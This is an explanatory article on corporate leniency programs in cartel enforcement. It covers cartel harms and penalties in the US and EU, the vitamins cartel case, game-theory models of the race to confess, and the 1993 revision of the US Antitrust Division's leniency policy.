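# Corporate leniency programs and the race to confess in cartel enforcement

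## What is a cartel, and why would an authority pardon one of its members?

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, or divide customers or markets. Antitrust authorities, which enforce competition law, treat cartels as among the most serious offences, but most of them run a leniency program, a published policy that cancels or reduces the penalties of cartel members that report the cartel and cooperate. The first member to report usually pays no fine. Later ones pay much or all of theirs, so each member has reason to fear that another will report first. The rush that can follow is called the race to confess. The United States started the first leniency program in 1978, and the European Union followed in 1996. Most jurisdictions had one by the time the International Chamber of Commerce published its manual on the subject (ICC, 2021).

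### What a cartel does to buyers

When competitors set their prices separately, a buyer who finds one seller too expensive can go to another. A cartel takes that option away. Suppose three firms make a chemical at a cost of $6 a kilo, and competition keeps the price near $7. If the three agree to charge $10, buyers pay the firms $3 more for every kilo they buy. Some buyers who would have bought at $7 go without, which benefits no one. Rigging bids or dividing up customers does the same harm, because the seller assigned to a customer faces no real rival for that customer's business.

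Cartels often harm households through goods that people don't associate with cartels. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined the fragrance makers Firmenich, Givaudan and International Flavors & Fragrances for exchanging price information about their dealings with Unilever, whose detergents and shampoos they scent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €471.9m fine on largest fragrance firms*, the conduct ran from March 2019 to March 2023. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that people across Europe "may have been paying more for their weekly shopping". According to the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements with an anti-competitive object as well as those with an anti-competitive effect, so the Commission need not prove or measure an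 overcharge.

The American counterpart is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every "conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words cover many ordinary contracts. According to its *Antitrust Statutes*, the U.S. Department of Justice therefore reserves criminal prosecution for "naked" restraints, agreements such as price fixing and bid rigging whose only purpose is to suppress competition.

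### Why outsiders can seldom prove it

Cartel members know that they are breaking the law, and they hide it. *Lessons Common to Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity* (Hammond, 2000), a speech by the director of criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describes the precautions taken by the cartel in lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed. The members set up bogus trade association meetings, created false documents and staggered their arrival times. Investigators had tapes of the meetings, in which the members laughed at the idea that an antitrust authority might catch them.

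Buyers have trouble detecting a cartel because they cannot see the price that competition would have produced. Rivals' prices tend to move together even without collusion, because rivals buy the same raw materials. In December 2025 the Commission fined several makers of car starter batteries and their trade association about €72 million for coordinating a surcharge. The Commission accepts that surcharges are generally a legitimate way to pass on raw material costs, and a buyer cannot tell from the invoice whether rivals secretly agreed on one.

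That leaves the members, who have the notes and messages and remember who promised what. Authorities do find some cartels without their help. The Commission, for example, opened the fragrance case on its own initiative. No one knows how many cartels authorities miss. American and European studies cited in *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), suggest that the undetected share is high and has hardly changed in decades, but Lapenta warns that these studies rest on strong assumptions.

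### The cartel's own weakness

Cartel members also have a reason to cheat on one another. If each of the three chemical firms sells 10 million kilos a year at the agreed price of $10, each earns $4 a kilo, or $40 million. A firm that quietly offers $9.50 and wins half of the other two firms' customers sells 20 million kilos at a margin of $3.50 and earns $70 million. If the others find out and the price falls back to $7, each firm earns about $10 million a year. Cheating therefore raises a firm's profit at first but lowers it once the others respond. Economists model this trade-off as a repeated game, and cheating is more attractive the longer the firm expects to go unnoticed.

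Courts will not enforce a cartel agreement, so members cannot sue a partner who breaks it, as lawful businesses could. They must rely on trust and the threat of a price war, which work only if members can check on one another. In the vitamins cartel, prosecutors charged that the firms held meetings and conversations to monitor and enforce the agreed prices and market shares. The monitoring that holds a cartel together also leaves each member with evidence that could convict the others.

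### What the members risk

In the United States, taking part in a cartel is a crime. The Sherman Act allows a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. A court may instead impose a fine of twice the gain from the crime or twice the victims' loss, even if this exceeds those limits (Collins, 2022, *Criminal Antitrust Law*). Victims can also sue under section 4 of the Clayton Act for three times their damages plus legal costs, according to The Business Professor, a legal reference site.

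The EU punishes cartels with administrative fines on companies. A fine can be up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in all its products, even if the cartel involved only a small part of its business. The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, which gives it the power to impose these fines, but under the timetable in MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the member states would not agree on a new text before 2027.

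| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater | Fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Individuals | Up to ten years in prison; fine of up to $1 million, or twice the gain or loss | No prison at EU level; some member states have criminal laws of their own |
| Victims' claims | Three times the loss, plus legal costs | Compensation for the loss, through national courts |

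Actual fines can run well past $100 million. The largest in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sherman Act Violations Resulting in Criminal Fines & Penalties* is the $925 million that Citicorp paid in 2017 for a cartel in currency trading. The Commission's four cartel decisions in 2025 imposed fines totaling about €860 million. Worldwide totals depend heavily on a few big cases. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021* puts them at $3.3 billion for 2025 and $602.5 million for 2024.

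Even sums like these can be too small to deter a firm that is unlikely to have to pay them. Say a cartel is worth $100 million to a member and the authority catches one cartel in six. A rational firm would stay out only if it expected a fine above $600 million if caught. In the EU, a firm with a turnover of $3 billion cannot be fined more than $300 million. An authority that cannot raise the fine has to raise the chance of catching the cartel, and the cartel's own members are best placed to help with that.

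### What a pardon is, and what it buys

Leniency is any cut in penalties that a cartel member earns by reporting and cooperating. Immunity, which older American texts call amnesty, is complete release from the authority's penalties, usually for the first reporter only. In the United States, leniency means that the Justice Department brings no criminal charges, and only one company can get it. The European Commission's *Leniency* describes a scheme that also reduces fines for firms that don't get immunity but whose evidence adds significantly to the case: 30 to 50 percent for the first such firm, 20 to 30 percent for the next, and up to 20 percent for any after that. In the fragrance case, which the Commission had opened itself, all three firms applied for leniency and each paid a reduced fine.

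To receive immunity under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, an applicant must report promptly once it discovers the conduct, confess as a company, cooperate throughout the investigation and use its best efforts to compensate the victims. It must not have coerced another firm into the cartel, and must clearly not have been the cartel's leader or originator. Of these roles, the EU excludes only coercers from immunity, and according to an EU paper for the OECD they can still earn a reduced fine.

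Because the order in which companies apply matters so much, authorities let an applicant hold its place in the queue with a marker while it finishes gathering evidence. A company's lawyers may find one incriminating message long before they can reconstruct ten years of meetings. Without a marker, they would have to choose between applying with little evidence and risking that a rival applies first. To get a marker in the United States, the applicant must report some evidence of a violation, name the industry or product, and identify itself. While it holds the marker, no other member of the same conspiracy can obtain one.

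The drawback of leniency is that a guilty company escapes its fine. By 2022, according to PYMNTS's *Companies That Alerted the EU to Cartels Dodged 10B in Fines*, immunity had spared companies about €10 billion in EU fines since 2006. That figure overstates what the Commission gave up, because it might never have learned of many of these cartels otherwise. Letting guilty companies go unpunished is still morally uncomfortable, and Hammond (2000), in *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through an Effective Leniency Program*, admitted that his office "had to swallow hard" over applicants it would rather have prosecuted.

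In exchange, the authority gets a witness against every other member, and the overcharge stops sooner. Authorities now rely heavily on such witnesses. In a 2017 OECD survey that Lapenta cites, leniency applications accounted for 45 to 55 percent of detected cartel cases in countries such as Canada and Germany, and for 80 percent in the EU. These figures cover only detected cartels, so they don't measure how many more would have stayed hidden without leniency.

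The offer of a pardon may also weaken cartels before anyone accepts it. The CMA's *Applications for leniency and no action in cartel cases*, guidance from the British competition authority, argues that leniency creates distrust among members and so makes cartels less likely to last, or to form at all. Hammond illustrated the point with an emergency meeting of five conspirators at which one fails to appear. The other four cannot tell whether he has gone to the authorities or missed his plane. However, the offer could encourage cartels, because a firm that expects to be forgiven has less to lose by joining one.

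### The vitamins cartel

The cartel that enforcers of the period cited most often ran from January 1990 into February 1999. Hoffmann-La Roche of Switzerland, BASF of Germany and Rhône-Poulenc of France together controlled about three quarters of a vitamin market worth $3 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cartel to Pay $725 Million in Vitamin Price Fixing*. They and other producers fixed the prices of vitamins A, B2, B5, C and E and of beta carotene, divided sales volumes among themselves, and rigged bids for the vitamin mixtures that go into breakfast cereal and other processed foods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999) put the affected American commerce at more than $5 billion.

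Roche had a chance to get out of the vitamin cartel early. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to taking part in a citric acid cartel, paid a $14 million fine and promised to cooperate with the Justice Department. The Antitrust Division then told Roche about its still-covert investigation of the vitamin industry and interviewed two top Roche executives who had responsibilities in both businesses. They denied knowing of any vitamin cartel. Roche went on leading it for roughly two more years, knowing that investigators were looking.

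The Division already suspected a cartel but had obtained only a false denial. It lacked an insider until Rhône-Poulenc came forward under the leniency program. Gary Spratling, the Division's senior criminal enforcement official, said his office had needed the French firm's information "to crack the largest antitrust conspiracy uncovered to date". On 20 May 1999 the Department announced that Roche would plead guilty and pay $500 million, then the largest criminal fine it had ever obtained, and that BASF would pay $225 million. The ordinary maximum for a company was $10 million at the time, but the rule allowing fines of up to twice the gain or loss made these larger ones possible. Rhône-Poulenc had conspired with both firms but paid no criminal fine in the United States.

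Two Roche executives also received prison sentences. Kuno Sommer, a marketing director who had lied to the investigators in 1997, served four months, and Roland Brönnimann, who had run the vitamins division, received five months. Both travelled to the United States voluntarily to plead guilty, although Switzerland had no extradition treaty with the United States that covered antitrust offences.

Fear of prison was probably not Rhône-Poulenc's reason for seeking leniency. Hammond pointed out that its culpable executives lived outside the United States and that the French extradition treaty did not cover antitrust crimes. He concluded that the company had mainly wanted to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine, and he took this as a sign that leniency could work in places that do not jail executives. This is one prosecutor's reading of one company's motives, and he offered it while recommending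 the program to foreign authorities.

The pardon did not cover the buyers' claims, and all three firms still faced civil suits. In November 1999 seven vitamin makers settled with corporate buyers for more than $1.03 billion, a record for a case of that kind. The American decision also did not bind European authorities. When the Commission fined eight vitamin producers a total of €855 million in November 2001, Roche's share was €462 million and BASF's was €296 million, according to DW's *Record Fines for Vitamin Cartels* (2001). Rhône-Poulenc, which had by then become Aventis, was fined only €5.04 million, according to the trade publication Just Food.

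## How does a pardon for the first to report break up a cartel?

An offer of immunity can damage a cartel in two ways. It makes cheating more profitable, because a firm that undercuts its partners can report them the same day and escape the fine. It also gives each member a reason to confess before the others once an investigation begins. Economists have studied both effects with game theory, and a cartel of two firms is enough to illustrate their arguments. The profits and fines in the example are made-up round numbers.

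### A cartel of two firms

Two identical firms sell in the same market, period after period. While both keep to the cartel price, each earns 10 a period. If one secretly undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 20 that period, while its partner earns nothing. The two then compete, and both earn 0 from then on. *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) uses the same proportions: nothing from competition, one share each from collusion, and two shares for a firm that cheats.

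Whether a firm cheats depends on how much it values the later profits it would lose. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of next period's profit and lies between 0 and 1. At a δ of 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 today. Without an antitrust authority, staying in the cartel is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 20. The cartel therefore holds if δ is at least 0.5.

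Now suppose an authority has a 0.1 chance in each period of detecting and convicting the cartel. A conviction costs each firm a fine of 40 and ends the cartel for good. The expected fine is 4 a period, which leaves each firm an average of 6 per period of collusion, and the cartel has a 0.9 chance of surviving into the next period. The cartel's value to each firm is therefore V = 6 + 0.9δV, so V = 6/(1 − 0.9δ).

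A firm that undercuts still has evidence of the agreement in its files, so it runs the same 0.1 risk of a fine in that period. After subtracting the expected fine of 4, cheating is worth 20 − 4 = 16. The cartel is worth at least 16 only if δ is 0.69 or more, so ordinary enforcement already prevents cartels among less patient firms, those with a δ between 0.5 and 0.69.

Then the authority promises immunity to the first firm that reports. The cheating firm can now undercut its partner, report the cartel and keep the full 20. For the cartel to hold, V must be at least 20, which requires a δ of 0.78 or more. Leniency removes the fine that would otherwise reduce the profit from cheating. Harrington (2008), in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, calls this the Deviator Amnesty Effect.

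In this version of the model, firms with a δ below 0.78 do not form a cartel, because each knows that the other would cheat and report. Firms with a higher δ form one and keep quiet. The leniency offer deters some cartels even though no firm ever applies, so an authority cannot judge its program only by the number of firms that come forward.

### Why a partial discount fails before an investigation

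Leniency has this effect only if the discount is nearly complete. If the cheating firm doesn't report, it faces a 0.1 chance of a fine of 40, an expected cost of 4. If it reports, it is certain to be convicted and pays the rest of the fine after the discount. Reporting is worthwhile only if that remainder is less than 4, so the discount must exceed 90 percent. Chen and Rey derive the general rule that the discount must exceed one minus the chance of detection. If the authority finds only one cartel in fifty per period, a firm will report only if the discount exceeds 98 percent.

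The table applies the rule to the two firms.

| What the first reporter pays | Value of cheating | Lowest δ at which the cartel holds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no leniency) | 16 | 0.69 |
| 10 (75 percent off) | 16 | 0.69 |
| 2 (95 percent off) | 18 | 0.74 |
| Nothing (immunity) | 20 | 0.78 |
| Nothing, and receives 20 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Nothing, and receives 40 | 60 | 1 |

The EU's 1996 program offered a discount of at least 75 percent to a firm that reported a cartel before an investigation. In this example, a 75 percent discount would not give a firm reason to report, because a certain fine of 10 is worse than a small risk of paying 40.

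### Paying the first reporter

The last two rows of the table go beyond a pardon. If the authority pays the first reporter 40, a firm that undercuts and reports ends up with 60. The cartel earns each firm an average of 6 a period and lasts an average of ten periods, so staying in it is worth 60 before discounting. At any δ below 1, cheating is therefore worth more.

The reward of 40 equals the other firm's fine, so the scheme costs the taxpayer nothing. Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, proposed using the other cartel members' fines to reward the first to report. He distinguished these "courageous" programs from the "moderate" ones that authorities actually run, which only reduce or cancel penalties. He showed that, if fines are high enough, a courageous program achieves what economists call the first best. According to Harrington's summary, this means that no cartels form and the authority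 spends nothing on enforcement.

The fine needed depends on how patient the firms are. Suppose the authority detects no cartels on its own. The cartel is then worth 10/(1 − δ) to each firm, which is 200 at a δ of 0.95. Cheating is worth more only if the reward, and therefore the other firm's fine, is above 180. This fine is finite, as Spagnolo's result requires, but it is 18 times what a firm earns from the cartel in a period. Legal limits on fines, such as the EU's 10 percent of turnover, could rule it out.

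*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003), the paper that opened this line of research, set aside rewards for firms that have themselves colluded as "politically unfeasible". Chen and Rey object instead that the result for the two firms depends on a report ending the cartel for good. If the firms can start again at once, they can agree to collude and both report in every period. One receives 40 and the other pays 40, so on average they pay nothing. A reward of 32 would leave the pair paying 8 each period, or 4 each, which is the expected fine they faced before the program existed. Any higher reward would make collusion cheaper than it was without leniency.

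The disagreement therefore depends on what happens to an industry after a cartel is exposed. Chen and Rey expect an authority to keep such an industry under close scrutiny, and they treat the cartel's immediate restart as a simplification. Harrington's 2008 paper does not go beyond full immunity, but he thinks rewards may well be desirable.

### What changes when an investigation opens

Real cartels run for years before one member confesses. The constant chance of detection assumed so far cannot explain this, because if reporting was not worthwhile when the cartel formed, it never will be. In Harrington's explanation, the risk of conviction is low when the cartel forms and later rises far enough for a member to give up on collusion and apply for leniency.

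An investigation raises the risk in this way. Suppose the authority investigates the industry in one period out of three, and an investigation without a confession succeeds 30 percent of the time, which gives the 0.1 chance of conviction used so far. On the day the investigation opens, that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and each firm's expected fine rises from 4 to 12. A firm that reports alone now gains from any discount above 70 percent, so the 75 percent discount is worth taking, though it wasn't before.

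Suppose also that the investigation has frightened the firms into giving up the cartel, and each wants only to pay as little as possible. They must decide separately and at the same time whether to report. If only one reports, it gets immunity and the other pays 40. If both report, a coin toss decides who was first, so each pays 20 on average. The table shows each firm's expected payment.

| | The other firm stays silent | The other firm reports |
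|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 12 | 40 |
| Report | 0 | 20 |

Reporting costs each firm less whatever the other does, so both report. Each then has an expected cost of 20, compared with 12 if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Without leniency, a firm that reported would pay 40 for certain, so both would stay silent and risk being caught.

### When the cartel might survive

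A cartel may continue if the authority fails to prove its case, so a firm that reports gives up the profits it could still have earned from collusion. Motta and Polo identified this as the main difference between a cartel and a lone offender. Economists had already shown that someone who commits a single offence will confess if the reduced penalty is less than the expected one. A cartel member needs a larger reduction to make up for the lost profits.

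Suppose a surviving cartel is worth 20 to each firm, which is its value when δ is 0.78, the lowest δ at which it can withstand immunity. If both firms stay silent, the cartel has a 0.7 chance of surviving, which is worth 14 to each firm, and the expected fine is 12, so each firm gains 2. A firm that reports while the other stays silent avoids the fine but loses the cartel, which leaves it with 0. Each firm now does better to stay silent if the other does, but still does better to report if the other reports.

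Whether a firm should report depends on how much it trusts its partner. Let q be the firm's estimate of the chance that its partner stays silent. Silence is then worth 2q − 40(1 − q), and reporting is worth −20(1 − q). Silence is better only if 2q is at least 20(1 − q). That requires q to be at least 20/22, or about 91 percent, so a firm that is 90 percent sure its partner will stay silent should still report.

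The threshold is so high because one possible mistake loses a firm far more than the other. A firm that reports on a partner who would have kept quiet loses 2, while a firm that keeps quiet when its partner reports loses 20, because it pays 40 for certain instead of having an even chance of paying nothing. An earlier version of Spagnolo's paper, *Divide et Impera. Optimal Deterrence Mechanisms Against Cartels and Organized Crime*, describes this as a way in which even moderate leniency can deter, by making collusion riskier in a sense defined by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Their test for a game like this one is what a player would do if it thought the other was equally likely to report or stay silent. In that case, staying silent has an expected loss of 19 and reporting a loss of 10.

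More patient firms need less confidence in each other. At a δ of 0.9, the cartel is worth about 32 to each firm, mutual silence is worth about 10, and a firm needs to be only 66 percent sure that its partner will stay silent. That is still a lot of trust to place in a firm that has broken the law for years and has just learned of the investigation. A small reward for reporting would restore the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in the cartel worth 20, any reward above 2 makes reporting the better choice whatever the other firm does.

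### Should the offer stay open once an investigation has begun?

In the race to confess, immunity during an investigation makes the firms talk. It also lets a guilty firm wait until it hears of an investigation to decide whether to confess. Theory papers differ on whether the authority should allow this.

Motta and Polo strongly favor keeping leniency available after an investigation opens. In their model, a program that closes at that point has no effect. Firms accept a given risk of conviction when they decide to collude, and that risk stays the same until an investigation opens, so they have no new reason to report before then. If the offer remains open, the jump in risk leads them to confess.

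The two-firm example contradicts this, since immunity before an investigation raised the threshold from 0.69 to 0.78. The results differ because Motta and Polo assume that the authority cannot convict an industry in which one member is cheating on the others. A firm that undercuts therefore avoids the fine and keeps its 20 with or without leniency, so the threshold is 0.78 in both cases. Harrington assumes, as do Chen and Rey, that the authority can convict the cheating firm for its part in the agreement, so leniency can spare it a fine. Their assumption is closer to practice, since the European Commission fined the vitamin producers in 2001 for a cartel that had ended in 1999.

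Chen and Rey find that some leniency before an investigation is always worthwhile. They would keep the offer open after an investigation begins if investigations are unlikely to succeed without a confession. For less patient firms, they would do so only if investigations are also frequent. They also find that when an investigation has poor prospects, it can make sense to offer more leniency after it opens than before. The European program of 1996 did the reverse, cutting fines by 75 to 100 percent before an investigation and by 50 to 75 percent after.

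Harrington gives the most exact rule. The authority should withdraw the offer of immunity once its chance of winning without a confession passes (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of firms in the cartel. For two firms, the cut-off is one half. If each faces a fine of 40 and the chance of conviction is 0.3, the offer raises what each expects to pay from 12 to 20. If the chance is 0.8, the offer lowers it from 32 to 20. The cut-off rises with the number of firms because more of them compete for a single pardon. Ten firms that all rush to report expect to pay 36 each on average, so immunity raises their expected fines only if the chance of conviction is below 90 percent.

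Harrington's rule has its benefit when firms are deciding whether to go on colluding and can foresee how the race to confess will end. By the middle of a case, the rule can look wrong to a prosecutor, because an authority with an 85 percent chance of convicting ten firms would be letting one go for evidence it probably doesn't need. Similarly, under the American program, a company can qualify after an investigation has started only if the Justice Department does not yet have evidence likely to result in a sustainable conviction.

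Whether leniency helps also depends on the authority's budget. Motta and Polo assume a fixed number of officials, whom the authority can divide into many small teams or a few large ones. With small teams, it can investigate more industries but convicts less often. An authority with enough money to deter every cartel with full fines should offer no leniency, since a discount would only make collusion cheaper. One with a moderate budget should waive the whole fine. Firms will then confess even when the chance of conviction is fairly low, so the authority can use smaller teams and cover more industries. If the budget is so small that investigations almost never succeed, firms have nothing to fear and leniency does no good.

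### How generous, and to how many

Leniency also lowers the penalties that firms expect from being in a cartel, because any member may one day get the pardon. Harrington calls this the Cartel Amnesty Effect, and it works against the Deviator Amnesty Effect. A third effect, which he calls the Race to the Courthouse Effect, can raise the cartel's expected penalties when the program becomes more generous.

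An example shows how the last two can conflict. Suppose the full fine is 40, the first firm to report pays 20, and the chance of conviction if neither reports is 0.45. A firm expects to pay 18 if both stay silent and 20 if it alone reports, so neither reports. If the authority cuts the reporter's fine to 16, reporting alone becomes cheaper than silence, and both firms report. Each is equally likely to be first, so each expects to pay 28, the average of 16 and 40. The cut has raised the expected payment from 18 to 28. Had the chance of conviction been 0.8, both firms would have reported under either offer, and the cut would have lowered each firm's expected payment from 30 to 28.

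When the reporter's fine is already low, cutting it further helps a firm that cheats more than one that stays loyal. Each unit the authority takes off the fine is worth a full unit today to a firm that cheats and reports alone, but only half a unit or less to a loyal member, at some later date, if a race to report ever happens. Harrington concludes that waiving the whole fine is usually the best policy, and he proves it for cases in which weak evidence against a cartel is more common than strong evidence. He found a three-firm example in which the best program waived only 43 percent of the fine, but it required strong evidence to be far more common than weak. Even there, the full waiver did almost as well, with a chance of collusion in the first period of about 0.0007, against 0.0005 under the best program.

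The same reasoning explains why only one firm should get the pardon. A firm that cheats and reports does so alone, so it gains nothing from a discount for the second reporter. The discount does help members that stay loyal until the end and then all report together. Suppose the second reporter pays half. Two firms that both report then expect to pay 10 each, less than the 12 they would have expected to pay by staying silent.

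Harrington therefore finds no justification in his model for the EU's reduced fines for later applicants. He adds that they could be justified if more witnesses strengthened the case, but his model assumes that one confession always leads to conviction. In the fragrance case all three firms received reductions, and the Commission may well have needed more than one account of the cartel. Chen and Rey agree with Harrington that only the first firm to report should benefit. Motta and Polo give the discount to every firm that cooperates, and an earlier version of their paper found that restricting it to the first was worse. Harrington's argument for a single pardon depends on the Deviator Amnesty Effect, which their model doesn't include.

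### When the firms know different things

In all of these models the firms share the same information, so they all report or none of them does. In practice one firm usually reports alone, and the others seem not to have expected it. *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* (Harrington, 2013) accounts for this by letting each firm form its own estimate of how strong the authority's case is.

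Firms have several reasons to disagree about this. A customer may have voiced its suspicions to one seller but not another. After the surprise inspections known as dawn raids, each firm knows what officials took from its own offices but can only guess what they took from the others. A firm may also be in two cartels at once. Archer Daniels Midland, an American food processor, was in both the citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels, and the investigation of the first led to the discovery of the second. It had reason to worry about sodium gluconate before its partners that sold no citric acid did. Roche was in a similar position when prosecutors told it in 1997 about their covert vitamins investigation.

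A firm in this position may apply because it thinks the authority will convict it, which Harrington calls the prosecution effect, or because it thinks its partner is about to apply, which he calls the pre-emption effect. Suppose the cartel has already broken down, the full fine is 40, and the first reporter pays 10. A firm that puts the chance of conviction at 20 percent expects to pay 8 if both keep quiet, so the risk of conviction alone doesn't make reporting worthwhile. But if its partner reports, the firm pays 40 by staying silent and 25 on average by reporting too. Reporting is therefore the better choice once the firm thinks the chance that its partner will report is above 12 percent.

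Even if the partner has seen no sign of trouble itself, it has more reason to report because it knows that the other firm could report out of fear. Harrington shows that if the program waives enough of the fine, every firm applies, even one that thinks the authority's case is weak. When the discount is small, private information about the strength of the case does not always increase applications. He also finds that a more aggressive authority makes each firm more afraid of conviction and more afraid that the other firm will report out of fear.

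Harrington limits this model to firms whose cartel has already collapsed. It explains who confesses and when, but it does not show that leniency leads to fewer cartels. The model also predicts confessions only if the authority poses some threat of its own, since firms that face no chance of conviction and can rely on one another have no reason to report. Harrington notes that laboratory subjects have reported even in that situation, which suggests that people trust one another less than the theory assumes.

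### Where the models are weakest

Immunity alone cannot break up the example cartel before an investigation opens if the firms are very patient. At a δ of 0.9, the cartel is worth about 32 to each firm, while a firm that undercuts and reports gets only 20. A reward of 12 could break it up. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, finds something similar in a model where firms choose how far to raise prices, knowing that a bigger increase is more profitable but easier to detect. Leniency has no effect on firms that are patient enough, and it may even lead them to collude more.

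The papers also assume that a single report always leads to a conviction. A firm whose evidence might not convince a court would give up the cartel without being sure of ending it for the others, so it might prefer to wait. Most of the papers also treat the authority's own chance of catching a cartel as fixed. In practice, officials who are busy with leniency applicants have less time to look for other cartels. Harrington and Chang (2015) show in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* that a program can increase the number of cartels for this reason.

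## Why did the American program start working in 1993?

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department (DOJ) started the American leniency program in 1978 and received about one application a year until it rewrote the terms in August 1993. Within a few years, it was receiving more than one a month. Companies that qualified paid no criminal fine under either version, but the new terms made leniency easier to predict and kept it available after an investigation had begun.

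### The program of 1978

Under the 1978 program, a company could escape prosecution if it reported its cartel before an investigation was under way. Prosecutors had a good deal of discretion over whom to accept, so a company's lawyers could not promise that it would be accepted. Hammond, who later directed the Division's criminal enforcement, conceded that the program had not led to the detection of a single international cartel.

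In the two-firm cartel described earlier, even a small doubt about getting a pardon can keep a firm from confessing. A firm that stays silent runs a 10 percent risk of a fine of 40, an expected cost of 4. Suppose the Division uses the confession to convict any firm it refuses to pardon. A firm that rates its chance of acceptance at 85 percent then expects to pay 6 if it confesses, so it does better to stay silent. Confessing is the better choice only if the firm is more than 90 percent sure of acceptance. A program could therefore accept most of the firms that apply and still get hardly any applications.

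The offer also lapsed once officials opened an investigation, just when the risk of conviction jumps.

### Automatic immunity before an investigation

DOJ's Antitrust Division issued its new *Corporate Leniency Policy* on 10 August 1993. The policy offers two routes to immunity, which American lawyers call Type A and Type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| When the company reports | Before an investigation | Before or after one begins |
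| What the Division already has | No information about the cartel from any other source | Not yet enough evidence to make a lasting conviction of the company likely |
| Place in the queue | No separate condition | First to come forward and qualify |
| Ending its part | Prompt and effective action on discovering the cartel | Same |
| Cooperation | Candid, complete and continuing | Same, and it must advance the investigation |
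| Confession | By the company, not by isolated executives | Same |
| Victims | Restitution where possible | Same |
| Role in the cartel | No coercion, and clearly not the leader or originator | Part of a general test of fairness to others |
| Employees who confess and cooperate | Automatic immunity | Case by case |

If a company meets the Type A conditions, the Division has to grant immunity, even if prosecutors would rather convict that company than its partners. The Division must not have already heard about the cartel from another source, so there is no separate rule that a Type A applicant must be first.

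Most of the conditions concern steps a company can still take after it discovers the cartel, such as stopping, cooperating and compensating victims. A company cannot change the role it has already played, so the Division had to make the condition about that role predictable. Hammond explained that this condition excluded only a cartel's single organizer or ringleader. If two firms had led a cartel of five, all five could still qualify.

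An applicant also did not have to prove the whole case. In the cartel for graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in their furnaces, the applicant had played a minor part and missed the key meetings. The Division still used its information to obtain search warrants for several other members' offices. The six remaining conspirators soon pleaded guilty and paid nearly $300 million in fines.

The procedure still required some judgment. Staff recommended for or against an applicant, and the head of the Division decided. A company had no right to a meeting to contest an unfavorable recommendation, although it would generally get one. Leniency also gave no protection against victims' claims for triple damages, which Congress did not limit for leniency applicants until 2004.

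### Immunity after an investigation has begun

Type B leniency gave companies a reason to confess after learning that officials were looking at their industry. Under the 1978 program, a company could no longer win a pardon at that point, so it had nothing to gain from going first. From 1993, a pardon was still available, but only to the first company to confess. In the two-firm example, this change makes both firms report when both would otherwise have stayed silent.

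Type B is also open to a company that reports before an investigation but fails a Type A condition, perhaps because a customer has already complained to the Division. Immunity is less certain than under Type A because the Division must decide that granting it would not be unfair to others. The Division mainly considers how early the company came forward and whether it coerced or led the other members. The test is easy to pass before an investigation and gets harder as the Division gets closer to having enough evidence to convict, so waiting reduces a company's chance of immunity even if no other member reports.

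Companies began to come forward close together. Hammond (2002) reports in *Status Report* that the Division often heard from a second cartel member within days of the first, and sometimes within one business day. In the graphite electrodes case, the next company after the leniency applicant paid $32.5 million, the third paid $110 million and a fourth paid $135 million. Delay alone does not explain the increase, because American fines depend largely on how much each firm sold in the affected market.

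### Cover for employees

A company can confess only through the people who know what happened, and in the 1990s those people faced up to three years in prison. An executive who had attended the cartel's meetings had good reason to tell the company's lawyers nothing. Under Type A, all directors, officers and employees who admit their part and cooperate avoid prosecution along with the company, so the executive's best protection is to press the company to apply first.

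The 1993 text made no such promise to Type B employees, whom the Division would consider as if they had approached it on their own. Hammond's 2002 summary leaves out this distinction and describes all cooperating staff as protected, which was probably closer to practice. *DOJ Policy Changes Raise Antitrust Leniency Questions*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes a presumption, in place until 2022, that Type B covered current employees. Individuals could also apply without their company under a separate policy.

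### The Department's own figures

In 2000, Hammond told foreign enforcers that the program had cracked more international cartels in the previous five years than all of the Division's search warrants, secret tapes and FBI interrogations combined. By March 2002, he reported, cooperation from applicants had led to scores of convictions and well over $1.5 billion in fines in five years.

All of these figures come from the agency that ran the program, and Hammond presented some of them while urging other countries to copy it. Outsiders cannot check the counts because the Division keeps applicants' identities confidential unless they agree to disclosure or a court orders it. *Clarity, Confusion Collide* (2022), a legal news article, reports that the Division has also long refused to publish the number of applications. Economists testing the reform have had to work from the cases the Division brought.

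The timing doesn't settle the cause either. Hammond said companies and their lawyers took some time to gain confidence in the new terms, and he dated the surge to the second half of the decade. Lawyers may have waited to see the Division keep its word in a few cases. But penalties rose over the same years. Before the 1993 revision, the Division had never obtained an antitrust fine as high as $3 million. In the five years to late 2000, it obtained more than thirty of $10 million or more, and by then five companies had paid at least $100 million. Foreign executives also began to serve time in American prisons, including six from Roche and BASF after the vitamins case. A company considering confession in 1999 could therefore hope to avoid much heavier penalties than one in 1992.

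The program caused part of the rise in fines. Hammond attributed the record sums to the size of the international cartels that applicants had exposed, which were far larger than the domestic ones the Division had prosecuted before. Once some companies had paid those fines, others had more reason to confess.

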